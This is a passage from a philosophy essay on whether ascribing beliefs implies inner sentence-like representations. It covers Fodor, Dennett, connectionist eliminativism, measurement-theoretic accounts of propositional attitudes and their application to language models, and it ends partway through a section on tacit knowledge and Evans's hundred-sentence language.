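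Fodor then has to explain how one state can have both causal powers and a content that can be true or false. Someone who believes that if it rains it will pour, and who learns that it will rain, usually comes to believe that it will pour. The first two beliefs cause the third, and if they are true, the third must be true too. Computers show how a physical process can preserve truth in this way. They manipulate symbols according to their shapes, and a programmer can choose the rules so that true inputs yield true outputs. Fodor proposes that the brain does the same with sentences in an inner "language of thought".

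He also appeals to the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. We should expect this if both thoughts consist of the same parts arranged differently, but would have no reason to expect it if they were unstructured states with nothing in common.

Fodor's argument is an inference to the best explanation. It starts from facts about behaviour and thinking, not from the grammar of "believes", and its strength depends on how poorly rival explanations account for those facts. Inner maps are a good rival to inner sentences as an explanation of systematicity, because a map that can show a river north of a mountain can also show the mountain north of the river. Systematicity is therefore better evidence that the representations have parts than that they are sentences. Maps would also explain why a person who changes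 one belief seems to change many others without effort, since moving the mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else. But inner sentences more easily explain how people can hold inconsistent beliefs, or believe that there are some lakes to the east without any view about how many.

Another difficulty is the number of beliefs people have. Most people believe that river beds do not usually consist of blue beads, though they have probably never thought about it. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that a conventional computer would not have enough data structures to store all of a person's standing beliefs one by one. Defenders of Fodor's approach therefore require a stored representation only for beliefs that take part in an episode of reasoning, and treat the rest as dispositions. Egan objects that they have not explained how a dispositional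 belief could come to play a part in reasoning. They have also conceded that some belief ascriptions are true without a representation of the proposition believed.

### Schwitzgebel's dispositions

Dispositionalists hold that believing something is just having the right dispositions, such as agreeing when someone says it, relying on it when making plans and being surprised if it turns out to be false. Suppose that an alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States, becomes a football fan and groans when his team misses a field goal. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, although we have no idea what is inside his head.

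Early dispositionalists tried and failed to define each belief by the observable behaviour that goes with it. A woman who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and believes umbrellas keep off the rain, so the definition of one belief has to mention other beliefs and desires. Some people also hide what they believe. In 1937 a resident of Moscow who thought Stalin's purges were wrong would have been wise to behave like someone who approved of them.

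Eric Schwitzgebel has developed a more liberal version, in which the relevant dispositions include private reactions, such as feelings and what people silently say to themselves, as well as behaviour. The Muscovite believes that the purges are wrong partly because he condemns them in his own thoughts. Each belief has a stereotype, a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, and someone has the belief if her dispositions match the stereotype well enough. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel lets the person ascribing the belief judge, in context, in which respects and how closely the dispositions must match.

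On this account, ascribing a belief to someone does not commit the speaker to any particular internal state. Most dispositions have some physical basis. A rubber band stretches because of what it is made of, and Rudolfo presumably behaves as he does because of something inside him. But "Rudolfo believes that a field goal is worth three points" leaves open what that is. The account also allows for cases where there is no definite answer to whether someone has a belief. A language model might answer correctly that Paris is in France and then, when asked to plan a trip, route the traveller to Paris through Italian customs. It would match only part of the stereotype for believing that Paris is in France, and whether to say it has that belief could depend on why someone wants to know.

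### Dennett's chess program

Interpretationists again explain belief in terms of behaviour that an outside observer can interpret. In the best-known version, Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as when we predict a diver's path to the water. From the design stance, we assume that a system's parts do what they are for, and so predict that a jogger's pulse will rise as she runs uphill. From the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to a system and predict that it will act rationally given them. If Heddy believes a hurricane may be coming, we expect her to board up her windows and buy provisions. For Dennett, a system believes a proposition if and only if that belief appears in the most predictive interpretation of its behaviour.

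This seems to make too many things believers. We could predict that a rock will stay where it is by supposing that it likes it there. Dennett answers that physics predicts the rock's behaviour just as well, so the beliefs and desires are unnecessary, whereas we can hardly predict what people will do without them. Critics have noticed that this answer makes belief depend on who is predicting, since a being that could calculate the whole future from the positions of particles would never need the intentional stance, even for Heddy.

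Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would have beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In one of his examples, a programmer says of a chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The program stores no such rule, but it could still behave this way if it scored each position by counting the squares its pieces can reach and chose the move that led to the highest score. A queen in the open can reach more squares than any other piece, so the program would tend to bring it out in the first few moves.

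The programmer's remark is still useful. An opponent who hears it can expect the queen to appear early and plan to gain time by attacking it with less valuable pieces. She can do this without seeing the code, even for games the program has not yet played. On Dennett's view, this is enough to make the ascription true, because the belief, together with a desire to win, belongs to the interpretation that best predicts how the program plays.

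A representationalist could reply that the programmer is speaking figuratively, or that the belief is one of those that need no stored representation. Either way, the remark is poor evidence that the program stores a rule about queens. The program does contain representations, at least in the version just described. It keeps a record of where each piece stands and a score for each position, and uses both to choose its moves. But these representations have different contents from the belief that the programmer ascribes.

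*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses a comparison with simple pictures to argue that the belief is more than a convenient fiction. Each picture is a rectangle of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, but the printing process adds random errors. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions usually takes fewer. Ten bits are enough to identify one dot out of 900, so a picture with nine wrong dots takes ninety bits plus a short statement of the rule. As the errors increase, the list of exceptions grows, until the rule saves nothing and the pattern has gone. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

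We can likewise treat the programmer's remark as a short description of the program's play that allows for exceptions. If the description makes the record of many games easier to compress, the pattern exists in those games even if nobody has noticed it. The description does not have to predict every move. Dennett says that in chess the intentional stance can usually rule out only about ninety per cent of the legal moves. The pattern gives the ascription an objective basis without requiring an inner sentence about queens. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which cannot be found by cutting objects open but which physicists take seriously because they summarise real forces. He contrasts these with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is just as precisely defined but useless.

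Something must produce a real pattern, since a complex system's behaviour is unlikely to be so orderly by chance. But the same pattern can have very different causes. A printer could make the five bars by counting to ten over and over or by pressing a stamp onto the paper, and the picture might be the same. Two interpretations of a system can also attribute different beliefs to it and still predict its behaviour equally well. Dennett accepts that there may then be no fact about which is right.

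Egan describes a robot that behaves exactly like a typical human, but Martian scientists produce all its movements and speech by remote control. We could predict what it will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but Egan denies that these would be the robot's own, because its behaviour does not result from its own internal states. She compares it to a person who kills somebody under hypnosis and whom a court would not convict of murder. If she is right, being predictable from the intentional stance is strong evidence of belief but not the same thing as belief. Her added condition is much weaker than Fodor's theory, because it requires internal causes of the right kind but leaves open how the brain or the machine realises them.

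### A network with no place for single beliefs

By 1990 researchers were using small neural networks to model human memory, and some philosophers thought these models threatened the idea of belief. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) treat folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, as a theory. They argue that people who use it assume "propositional modularity". On this assumption, beliefs have contents and effects and are functionally discrete, so a person can lose one and keep the rest, and one can be active while another is not.

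They support this with examples. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough. People assume there is a fact about whether he used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

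Ramsey and colleagues then built a network to which such questions do not seem to apply. Network A had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to classify sixteen encoded sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also classified two sentences that were not in its training data, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, so it was more than a list of answers.

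Every answer Network A gives depends on many of its connection weights, and each weight helps it to answer many questions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether its representation of the fact that dogs have fur played a part in a given answer. They also trained a Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". B's weights differed from A's in many places, and no part of B held the new proposition. If the networks stored propositions separately, we would expect B to be A with an extra part. They also could not find a feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that all networks storing "Dogs have fur" would share. In folk psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur form a group we can generalise about.

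Ramsey and colleagues conclude that if networks of this kind are the right account of human memory, then people have no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The view that people have no beliefs is called eliminativism about belief. The argument applies only to networks that compete with psychological theories, and whose information is widely distributed across units that individually stand for nothing in particular. A network that showed how the brain implements a store of separate beliefs would be compatible with people having beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that the networks are the right account of memory. They point out that anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the same argument to reject the networks.

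Some critics reply that the belief could be the distinct pattern of activation that each sentence produces across the four hidden units. But the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas a standing belief can last for years. The critics could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that the same weights underlie all of these dispositions, so none can be active while the others are inactive. Nothing in the network, they argue, therefore corresponds to Clouseau using his belief about the hotel rather than his belief about the train.

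The network might also store propositions separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet somebody who knew the addresses could delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out such an arrangement and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers can look for one in today's language models. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of separable parts when they swapped Texas for California, but they altered the activations for a single prompt and did not show that the weights store each fact separately.

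Egan objects to an earlier step in the argument. She argues that a network's representation of a proposition can have effects even if no separate part of the network corresponds to it, because a state spread over many weights can still be a cause. In her comparison, geneticists rightly say that a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, even though the chemical structure that realises the gene may have no special importance in biochemistry. Egan also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which a researcher can add or delete a single representation even though the network stores it in a distributed way.

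Her more general reply is that ordinary talk about beliefs doesn't commit us to any view of how the mind stores them. Children have the concept of belief and use it well by the age of six or seven, but there is no evidence that they have any opinion on whether beliefs are separate structures. Adults mostly agree about who believes what, even though they disagree about what beliefs are or have no idea. Egan does think people treat beliefs as inner causes. When we say that a woman stopped smoking because she believed it was affecting her health, we seem to use "because" in the same sense as when we say that a fire started because of an overloaded circuit. Dennett would go further and say the ascription could be true even if neuroscientists found no inner states of the kind Fodor describes.

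Egan gives convincing evidence of what people assume when they ascribe beliefs, but weaker evidence that those ascriptions could all be true of a network like A. She accepts that people distinguish the belief that caused Clouseau to act from one that he merely had. If his memory were distributed in the way Ramsey and colleagues describe, something would still have to make it true that he relied on his belief about the hotel and not the one about the train. Egan suggests that the current pattern of activation might explain which beliefs are active, but she does not work this out for a case like his.

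Even if people wrongly assume that beliefs are discrete, beliefs may still exist. Ptolemy was badly mistaken about the planets, but he was still talking about planets. Ramsey and colleagues concede that no general principle determines when a theory's errors mean that its objects do not exist. They call it a judgement call, and think that the differences between folk psychology and their networks are deep enough to justify eliminativism. By 1996 Stich, one of those colleagues, doubted that any principles were strong enough to settle such questions.

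### From the ascription to the structure

Suppose a language model believes that Paris is in France. If Fodor is right about belief, and the belief takes part in the model's reasoning, the model contains a representation with that content. If Egan is right, internal states of the model play the causal role of that belief, but they may be spread across the whole network. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model has roughly the dispositions that people associate with the belief, and on Dennett's, its behaviour shows a pattern that ascribing the belief helps to predict. In both cases, the process behind the pattern might be as unlike the belief as a procedure for counting squares is unlike a rule about queens. Philosophers who compare propositions to numbers on a measuring scale also hold that a true ascription need not reveal the form of the inner state.

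The sentence "the model believes that Paris is in France" has the same grammar on all these accounts, so we cannot tell from its grammar which of the inferences is sound. We also learn nothing more about the model simply by adopting Fodor's account. If believing requires a representation, then we need evidence of a representation before we can say that the model believes something about Paris. A follower of Dennett could use the same sentence based on the model's answers alone, but would be claiming less by it. The answers support the hypothesis of an inner representation to the same degree whichever account we adopt.

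## Propositions as a scale for measuring minds

According to the measurement view, people use propositions to describe beliefs in the same way that they use numbers to describe lengths. The number two is not part of a plank that is two metres long, and the proposition that Paris is in France need not be part of the psychological state it picks out. *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011) dates the idea to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Paul Churchland, Hartry Field, Robert Stalnaker, Dennett and Donald Davidson began to argue for it. Robert Matthews developed it in *The measure of mind* (2007), and Glauer relies on it when he denies that Stanley's account of "knows how" implies anything about cognitive representations.

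The weaker form of the view concerns only the grammar of attitude ascriptions. In "Ana believes that it is sunny", the words "believes that it is sunny" may simply describe a property of Ana, as "weighs sixty kilograms" would, even though the sentence seems to relate her to a proposition. The stronger form, which Glauer accepts, is that ascribing attitudes really is measuring, so someone could write a formal theory of the measurement, like the one for length.

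### How numbers measure lengths

Measurement theorists start with an empirical structure, which consists of objects and the relations among them. For length, the objects could be rods, which we can compare side by side or lay end to end. The representing structure consists of numbers, which we can compare and add. To measure length is to assign each rod *a* a number *f*(*a*) so that

*a* is no longer than *b* if and only if *f*(*a*) ≤ *f*(*b*), and

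*f*(*a* joined to *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

Such a function is a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves chosen relations and may ignore all others. This one ignores the rods' colour and weight. Because it preserves joining, we can calculate, without moving the rods, that a two-foot rod and a three-foot rod will reach five feet together.

Ball's *Semantics as Measurement* describes two theorems behind this practice. A representation theorem establishes that a function of this kind exists if the objects and relations meet certain conditions. A uniqueness theorem shows that any two such functions differ only by a constant factor, as measurements in feet and inches do. We therefore have to choose a unit by giving some rod the number 1.

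Even the use of addition to combine lengths is a convention. Ball invents a unit called the squard, in which an object's length is the square of its length in yards. Rods of 3 and 4 yards measure 9 and 16 squards, and end to end they measure (√9 + √16)² = 49 squards. The scale is clumsy, but it captures every fact about length that yards capture. It can also mislead, because a 4-yard rod measures four times as many squards as a 2-yard rod (16 compared with 4) but is only twice as long.

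### Why 28 °C is not twice as warm as 14 °C

People make a similar mistake with temperature. Glauer gives the example of a sunny day at 28 °C and an autumn day at 14 °C. The first number is twice the second, but that ratio changes if we convert the readings to another scale, so the air is not twice as warm.

| Scale | Autumn day | Sunny day | Sunny ÷ autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 14 | 28 | 2.00 |
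| Fahrenheit | 57.2 | 82.4 | 1.44 |
| Kelvin | 287.15 | 301.15 | 1.05 |

Each row describes the same weather, so the ratio of 2 depends on where the Celsius scale has its zero. The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios have a physical meaning, and on that scale the sunny day is about 5 per cent warmer.

Other numerical relations stay the same after the conversion. The rise from 14 °C to 28 °C is twice the rise from 14 °C to 21 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 25.2 and 12.6 degrees, so the first is still twice the second. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32. Adding 32 changes the ratio between two readings, but it cancels out when we subtract one reading from another. Rizza (2025) describes how the measurement theorists Suppes and Zinnes used such transformations to characterise all the scales available for a property. If a relation between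 readings changes when we switch between equally good scales, we have no reason to think it belongs to the thing measured.

In 2004, Eli Dresner, who later wrote *Language and the Measure of Mind* (2010), gave the name "over-assignment of structure" to the mistake of assuming that every relation between numbers represents a physical relation between the measured objects. He argued that philosophers make a more general form of this mistake when they extend one set of concepts too far into another domain.

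### Reading the structure of sentences into a believer

Nothing in the definition of a homomorphism requires numbers. Matthews proposes that propositions can serve as the representing structure for psychological states, with the causal relations among the states corresponding to inferential relations among the propositions. Suppose Ana believes that the match is off if it rains. She hears rain on the roof and concludes that the match is off. If *m* assigns a proposition to each of her states, then

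states *s*₁ and *s*₂ together tend to cause *s*₃, and

*m*(*s*₁) and *m*(*s*₂) together entail *m*(*s*₃).

We can predict Ana's next state by working out what follows from the propositions, much as we predict the length of two joined rods by adding their lengths.

Many relations among propositions have no counterpart among Ana's mental states. The axioms of arithmetic entail infinitely many theorems, but Ana can believe the axioms without believing all the theorems. Anyone who proposes a measurement theory for belief therefore has to say which inferential relations the mapping between mental states and propositions preserves.

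The parts of a proposition, too, may not correspond to parts of an inner state. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is larger than Lyon" share the word "Paris". Someone who believes both may have two inner states with a common part that stands for Paris, but this follows from the ascriptions only if the mapping between propositions and inner states preserves such parts. Measurements of length, for example, don't preserve every property of numbers. Seven is prime, but this tells us nothing about a seven-foot plank, since the same plank is 84 inches long and 84 is not prime.

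Philosophers also disagree about whether propositions have parts. Some take the proposition that Paris is in France to be an ordered list containing Paris, France and the relation of being in. Others take it to be the set of all possible worlds in which Paris is in France, which has no part corresponding to the word "Paris". If both kinds of object can identify Ana's belief, then the parts of the list depend on the choice of scale, like the ratio of 2 between the Celsius readings, and are poor evidence about what is in Ana's head.

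### Glauer's argument about cognitive architecture

Glauer concludes that we cannot infer the empirical structure from the representing structure alone. We cannot even tell from the number 5 whether it measures a length or a weight. We need to know the property, the mapping, and which relations the mapping preserves. Likewise, a true ascription gives us a proposition, but we cannot tell from the ascription's form which features of the proposition have counterparts in the believer.

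Glauer uses this to separate the two projects in the dispute about skill. On his reading, Stanley studies the scale, and showing that "knows how" can be restated with "knows that" is like showing how to convert Fahrenheit to centigrade. Bartels and May study the objects being measured, like a physicist who asks whether welding two rods together changes their combined length. Glauer rejects Stanley's claim to have investigated the nature of knowing how, because studying the centigrade scale is not studying the nature of temperature. He similarly objects that Toribio, in using the patient DF, described properties of DF's psychological states without showing that a proposition could not represent states with those properties.

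The argument leaves open whether believers have inner sentences. If psychologists examined many beliefs and found that the parts of the propositions matched parts of the inner states, they could then infer a state's parts from a new ascription, as a doctor relies on a calibrated thermometer. But they would first need evidence about the inner states that did not come from the ascriptions.

### Real states without inner propositions

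On the measurement view, a psychological state produces behaviour, and a proposition only identifies the state. Some philosophers fear that this makes beliefs convenient fictions. Glauer answers with the example of a pole that has to fit a rack. The pole's length determines whether it fits, and the number of centimetres has no effect. But the length is real, and once we have chosen a scale, there is an objectively correct number for it. On this view, beliefs are real in the same way.

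Glauer's view also avoids the puzzle of how propositions, which cause nothing, can affect what people do, because only the psychological states need to have effects. Matthews (2007) likewise holds, in *Elaboration and Explication of the Proposed Measurement‐Theoretic Account*, that attitude ascriptions represent internal states with causal powers.

Tim Crane thinks the comparison between propositions and numbers fails. We can arbitrarily choose to give the weight of a bag of sugar as 1 kilogram or 2.2 pounds, but a belief with a different proposition would be a different belief. Joseph Melia replied that propositions involve arbitrary choices too, since we could list the parts of a proposition as ⟨Paris, in, France⟩ or as ⟨in, Paris, France⟩. In *Numbers and Propositions*, Crane (1992) accepts this but denies that it matters, because both lists are true in the same circumstances and represent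 the world as being the same way, so they play the same role. Mathematicians can similarly define the number 3 as either of two different sets. After they pick one, we still have to choose between kilograms and pounds, and Crane finds no corresponding choice for beliefs.

Crane is probably right that belief has no obvious equivalent of a unit. But counting has none either, and a box of twelve eggs does not contain the number twelve. He mainly objects to the claim that believing is not a genuine relation to a proposition. Matthews defends that claim in a 2017 reply to another critic, Rattan. According to the abstract in PhilPeople's *Robert J. Matthews*, he argues that measurement accounts can explain the normative and perspectival aspects of attitudes equally well without such a relation. Even if Crane is right, little follows about internal structure. Being a citizen of France is a genuine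 relation to France, but we can't infer anything about a person's anatomy from it.

### Cheap mappings

Glauer himself points out a more serious problem with the measurement view, which is that homomorphisms are easy to find. He thinks there are any number of them between any two structures, and that even the course of the sun and stars can be mapped onto the structure of propositions. If so, we learn almost nothing about a system from the fact that some mapping exists between its states and a set of propositions.

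Philosophers of computation have faced the same difficulty. According to early accounts, a physical system performs a computation if we can map its states to the steps of the computation. Critics argued that on this definition almost anything computes almost anything. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that the mapping must also preserve the effects of interventions. Let *L* be the physical system and *H* the computation. For each permitted intervention *i* on the system, ω(*i*) is the corresponding intervention on the computation, and τ translates states of the system into states of the computation. The requirement is that

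τ(Run(*L* after *i*)) = Run(*H* after ω(*i*)).

We should get the same result whether we intervene on the system and translate the outcome or translate the intervention and run the computation.

One of their examples is a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate checks whether the first two inputs match, another checks the last two, and a final gate checks whether the two results agree. They also describe a small neural network with no such gates. Two of its hidden units take equal values exactly when the first two inputs match, so in the mapping, equal values correspond to a "yes" from the first gate. Suppose the first two inputs differ, and we give the two units the values they would have if the inputs matched. The network's output then changes just as the circuit's would if we forced the first gate to "yes". The mapping therefore captures something about how the network works that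 we could not establish from its ordinary inputs and outputs alone.

However, preserving interventions is not enough if any mapping is allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also tested this on language models with random weights, using the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. They trained flexible mappings between the networks and an algorithm for the task. Interventions then changed the networks' output as the algorithm predicted 100 per cent of the time, although the networks could not do the task. A flexible enough mapping can supply the structure that the network lacks, just as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

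Limiting the mappings to simple ones helps, because Sutter and colleagues' proof does not apply to linear mappings, the only kind most researchers allow. Sutter and colleagues also found that as a network's training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that the simplicity of a successful mapping carries information about the network. But there is evidence that some networks encode information non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a non-linear mapping may be.

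Length measurement avoids this problem because the procedure is simple and we fix it in advance. If we could move the marks on a ruler after each reading, we could make any plank match any length, and the readings would carry no information about the planks. A mapping from states to propositions is informative when we fix it on some cases and it then succeeds on others where it could have failed.

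### Inner states or behaviour

Matthews takes propositions to measure internal states. Glauer doubts this and suspects that they measure structures of observable behaviour. People ascribe beliefs based on what others do, say, see and hear, together with rules of thumb such as that people believe what trustworthy acquaintances tell them. Glauer can tell that his reader knows the earth is roughly a sphere, because the reader must have learned it somewhere. He doesn't need to know when the reader was told or how the reader's brain stores it. The proposition sums up many possible histories that would all lead to similar behaviour. On this view, which Glauer considers close to Ryle's, accounts of attitudes and of cognitive representations would be complementary explanations of the same behaviour.

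The two versions give different results for Egan's robot, whose every movement Martians control remotely. The robot gets the same readings as an ordinary person if propositions measure behaviour. But if they measure internal causes, the ascriptions are false of the robot, just as a thermometer's reading is false when someone holds a match to the bulb.

Glauer's evidence that people ascribe beliefs by watching behaviour does not show which version is correct. We measure air temperature by the height of a column of mercury, and behaviour could indicate internal states in the same way. To find out whether it does, we would need to know whether systems that behave alike also have internal states with similar causal relations. Because humans have similar brains, ascriptions might be a fair guide to the internal states of other humans but a bad guide to those of a machine that learned to produce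 human text.

### Why the scale works, and the reply from Fodor's side

The measurement view explains part of the success of ascriptions. If the mapping preserves enough of the causal relations among Ana's states, we can reason about propositions to predict what she will conclude. But the view does not explain why her states stand in those relations. The theory of length likewise assumes that rods behave in an orderly way when we lay them end to end, and it takes physics to explain why they do.

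A follower of Fodor can answer that a language of thought would explain this orderliness. If so, the structure of the proposition does have a counterpart in the believer.

In *Troubles with the Received View*, another chapter of his book, Matthews examines two arguments for Fodor's position. The first is that beliefs being relations to inner representations would explain the features we know beliefs to have. He considers the case for this quite weak. The second is that cognitive science presupposes Fodor's position, so the success of the science supports the position. Matthews finds that some of the computational theories do not presuppose it, and that where they do, there is little or no empirical reason for it.

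He had already attacked Fodor's argument from systematicity. In a 1997 paper, which PhilPeople summarises, he called the explanation from Fodor's side "little more than a promissory note". He also thought Paul Smolensky's rival explanation, based on neural networks, failed, but he was cautiously optimistic that a better one would come. In 1994 he had complained that Fodor and his allies accepted only the kind of explanation that classical models, which process structured symbols, can provide.

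These replies weaken Fodor's argument but don't explain why thought is orderly. The idea of inner sentences has the advantage of offering a mechanism, so it is reasonable to keep it as one hypothesis in psychology.

### What a measurement of a language model would require

According to Ball, we can set up a scale only if we already know something about what we are measuring. Even to measure length with rods, we have to know that the rods should touch at their ends and not overlap. Around 1700, people could tell which of two things was warmer, but they had no temperature scale, and some thought that cold was a force of its own. Measuring the beliefs inside a language model is more like measuring temperature then than like measuring length today.

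A researcher would first have to say which states she is measuring. They could be activations at a given layer while the model processes a given text, or lasting dispositions in the weights. They could also belong either to the network or to the Assistant character it portrays. If she assigned propositions from outputs alone, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* does when it infers a model's latent beliefs, she would be measuring behaviour.

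Anyone measuring a mind has to choose a scale. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing its attitudes toward propositions, not only which concepts it represents. For example, a model that represents the proposition that Paris is in Italy might believe it, or might only be supposing it for the length of a story.

A language model's output probabilities don't directly measure how strongly it believes something, because they are probabilities of tokens. *Are language models rational?* (2024) identifies this as the main obstacle to defining degrees of belief for language models. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 after "The capital of France is". The remaining 0.3 may belong to words such as "located" or "the", which would continue the sentence without expressing any doubt. Researchers can convert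 such numbers into estimates that match how often the model is right, but *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) raises the possibility that this only produces useful probabilities and doesn't measure a confidence the model already has. The paper rejects this as an account of what researchers mean, and argues that they are trying to describe facts about the model. Whether they succeed depends on how they convert the output probabilities into estimates of confidence.

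The mapping from internal states to propositions has to preserve specified relations. Suppose one state is assigned the proposition that Paris is in France and another the proposition that Ana is in Paris. Together, they should make the model more likely to enter the state assigned to the proposition that Ana is in France. If the first state is replaced with the one for Paris being in Italy, the model should become more likely to enter the state for Ana being in Italy instead. The researcher should set the mapping using some texts and test it on others, and check that it does not work just as well on a network with random weights. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for calling a representation belief-like.

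The procedure also has to be stable. Ball imagines someone who tries to define the metre as the length of a rubber band, unaware that it stretches. A king's foot swells a little during the day, so it is an imprecise but workable standard. If a harmless change in the wording of a question led the procedure to assign the model a different belief about Paris, the procedure would be too unstable to use as a measure, like the rubber band.

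A mapping that passed these tests would still not show that the state for "Paris is in France" has separate parts for Paris and France. The researcher could test this by altering the supposed Paris part of that state and checking whether the same alteration changes the model's other beliefs about Paris as it should.

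## Tacit knowledge: ascriptions that do make a claim about structure

When linguists say that English speakers know the rules of English grammar, they mean that something in speakers' minds corresponds to the rules and shapes what they say, even if they can't state the rules. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. When we ascribe tacit knowledge to a system, we claim that its processing is organised in a way that corresponds to knowledge it cannot state. If the processing is organised differently, the ascription is false, however well it predicts what the system does.

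### Rules that people follow but cannot state

Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, explains shoe-tying with a story about a little man in the head who keeps a library. The man fetches a book called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads that he should take the left end of the lace in the left hand, and presses a button with that label. Wheels and levers then move the hand, and he goes on to the next instruction. The instructions explain how people tie their shoes. The little man only stands in for whatever faculties apply the information, and Fodor admits he knows of no correct theory of them. If psychologists could replace him with an automatic mechanism, like the one that stops Ryle's regress, we could say that people tacitly know instructions they have never read.

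Noam Chomsky similarly explained linguistic behaviour by proposing that speakers tacitly know grammatical rules. For example, English speakers shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "Who do you want to see?" but not in "Who do you want to win?", and few of them can say why. In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour. If a speaker can't say which set she follows, it is unclear what would make one set, rather than another, the one she tacitly knows.

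Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates the problem with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit a rule about pointy and floppy ears as well as they fit a rule about slitted and round pupils. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule describes its behaviour, but not why that rule fits.

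Tacitly known rules also seem to differ from beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls states that help cause beliefs without being beliefs "subdoxastic". In one of his examples, an experimenter shows each eye a pattern of random dots. The patterns are identical except that a section of one is shifted sideways. The viewer sees that section floating in front of or behind the rest, and believes that it looks that way. Some state in her visual system must have registered the shift, but she has no access to that state and cannot say why she believes what she does.

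People can usually report their beliefs, but Stich thinks this is only half of the difference. He describes an experiment in which men found a photograph of a girl more attractive when a retoucher had enlarged her pupils. They could not say what had changed, though some might have noticed if someone had asked about the pupils. Stich still hesitates to say that they had believed all along that the pupils were larger, because the state that registered the pupils was isolated from their reasoning. Beliefs are what he calls "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help someone infer almost any other, given suitable other beliefs.

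A linguist may tacitly know a rule and believe that her rival's theory is wrong if English has that rule. She doesn't conclude that the theory is wrong, and she may even publish arguments against the rule while it continues to shape her sentences. Gross (2010), in *Knowledge of Meaning, Conscious and Unconscious*, points out that semantics students can change their minds about the correct theory from one seminar to the next without speaking any differently.

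### A language with a hundred sentences

In 1981 Gareth Evans proposed an answer to Quine's question, using a language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Every sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *Fa* means that John is bald.

We can write down the meanings in two ways. The first theory is a list with 100 axioms, one for each sentence:

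*Fa* means that John is bald. *Ga* means that John is happy. *Fb* means that Harry is bald.

And so on. The second theory has 21 axioms. Ten say whom the names stand for, ten say what the predicates apply to, and the last says how they combine:

A sentence made of a predicate and a name is true if and only if the predicate applies to whatever the name stands for.

To work out *Fa* from the second theory, we look up *a* (John) and *F* (bald things) and apply the last axiom. We find that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald, which matches the list. The theories agree on all the other sentences too, so asking a fluent speaker what the sentences mean cannot show which theory she tacitly knows.

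Wright (1986) distinguishes two views of tacit knowledge of such a theory. A speaker might implicitly believe the axioms, or she might have dispositions to form beliefs about sentences in ways that the axioms' contents constrain. Evans took the second view. Someone tacitly knows that *a* stands for John if a single disposition leads her to take every sentence containing *a* as being about John. By a disposition, Evans meant a real state that causes all ten of these interpretations, not just a summary of them. A speaker who tacitly knows the list has a separate disposition for each sentence.

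The difference shows up when a speaker learns the language. Ten well-chosen sentences, such as *Fa*, *Gb* and so on up to *Oj*, together contain every word once. A speaker who learns what each word contributes to these ten can understand the other ninety without hearing them explained, while one who learns only what each whole sentence means can understand only those ten.

The pattern of loss after a brain injury is also informative. Suppose a speaker can no longer understand the ten sentences that contain *a*, but still understands the rest. One fault is enough to explain this if she has a single state for *a*. If she had stored the sentences separately and lost ten at random, the probability that those ten would be all the sentences containing some one word is

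20 / C(100, 10) ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹²,

or about one in 870 billion. There are 20 words, and C(100, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten sentences out of a hundred.

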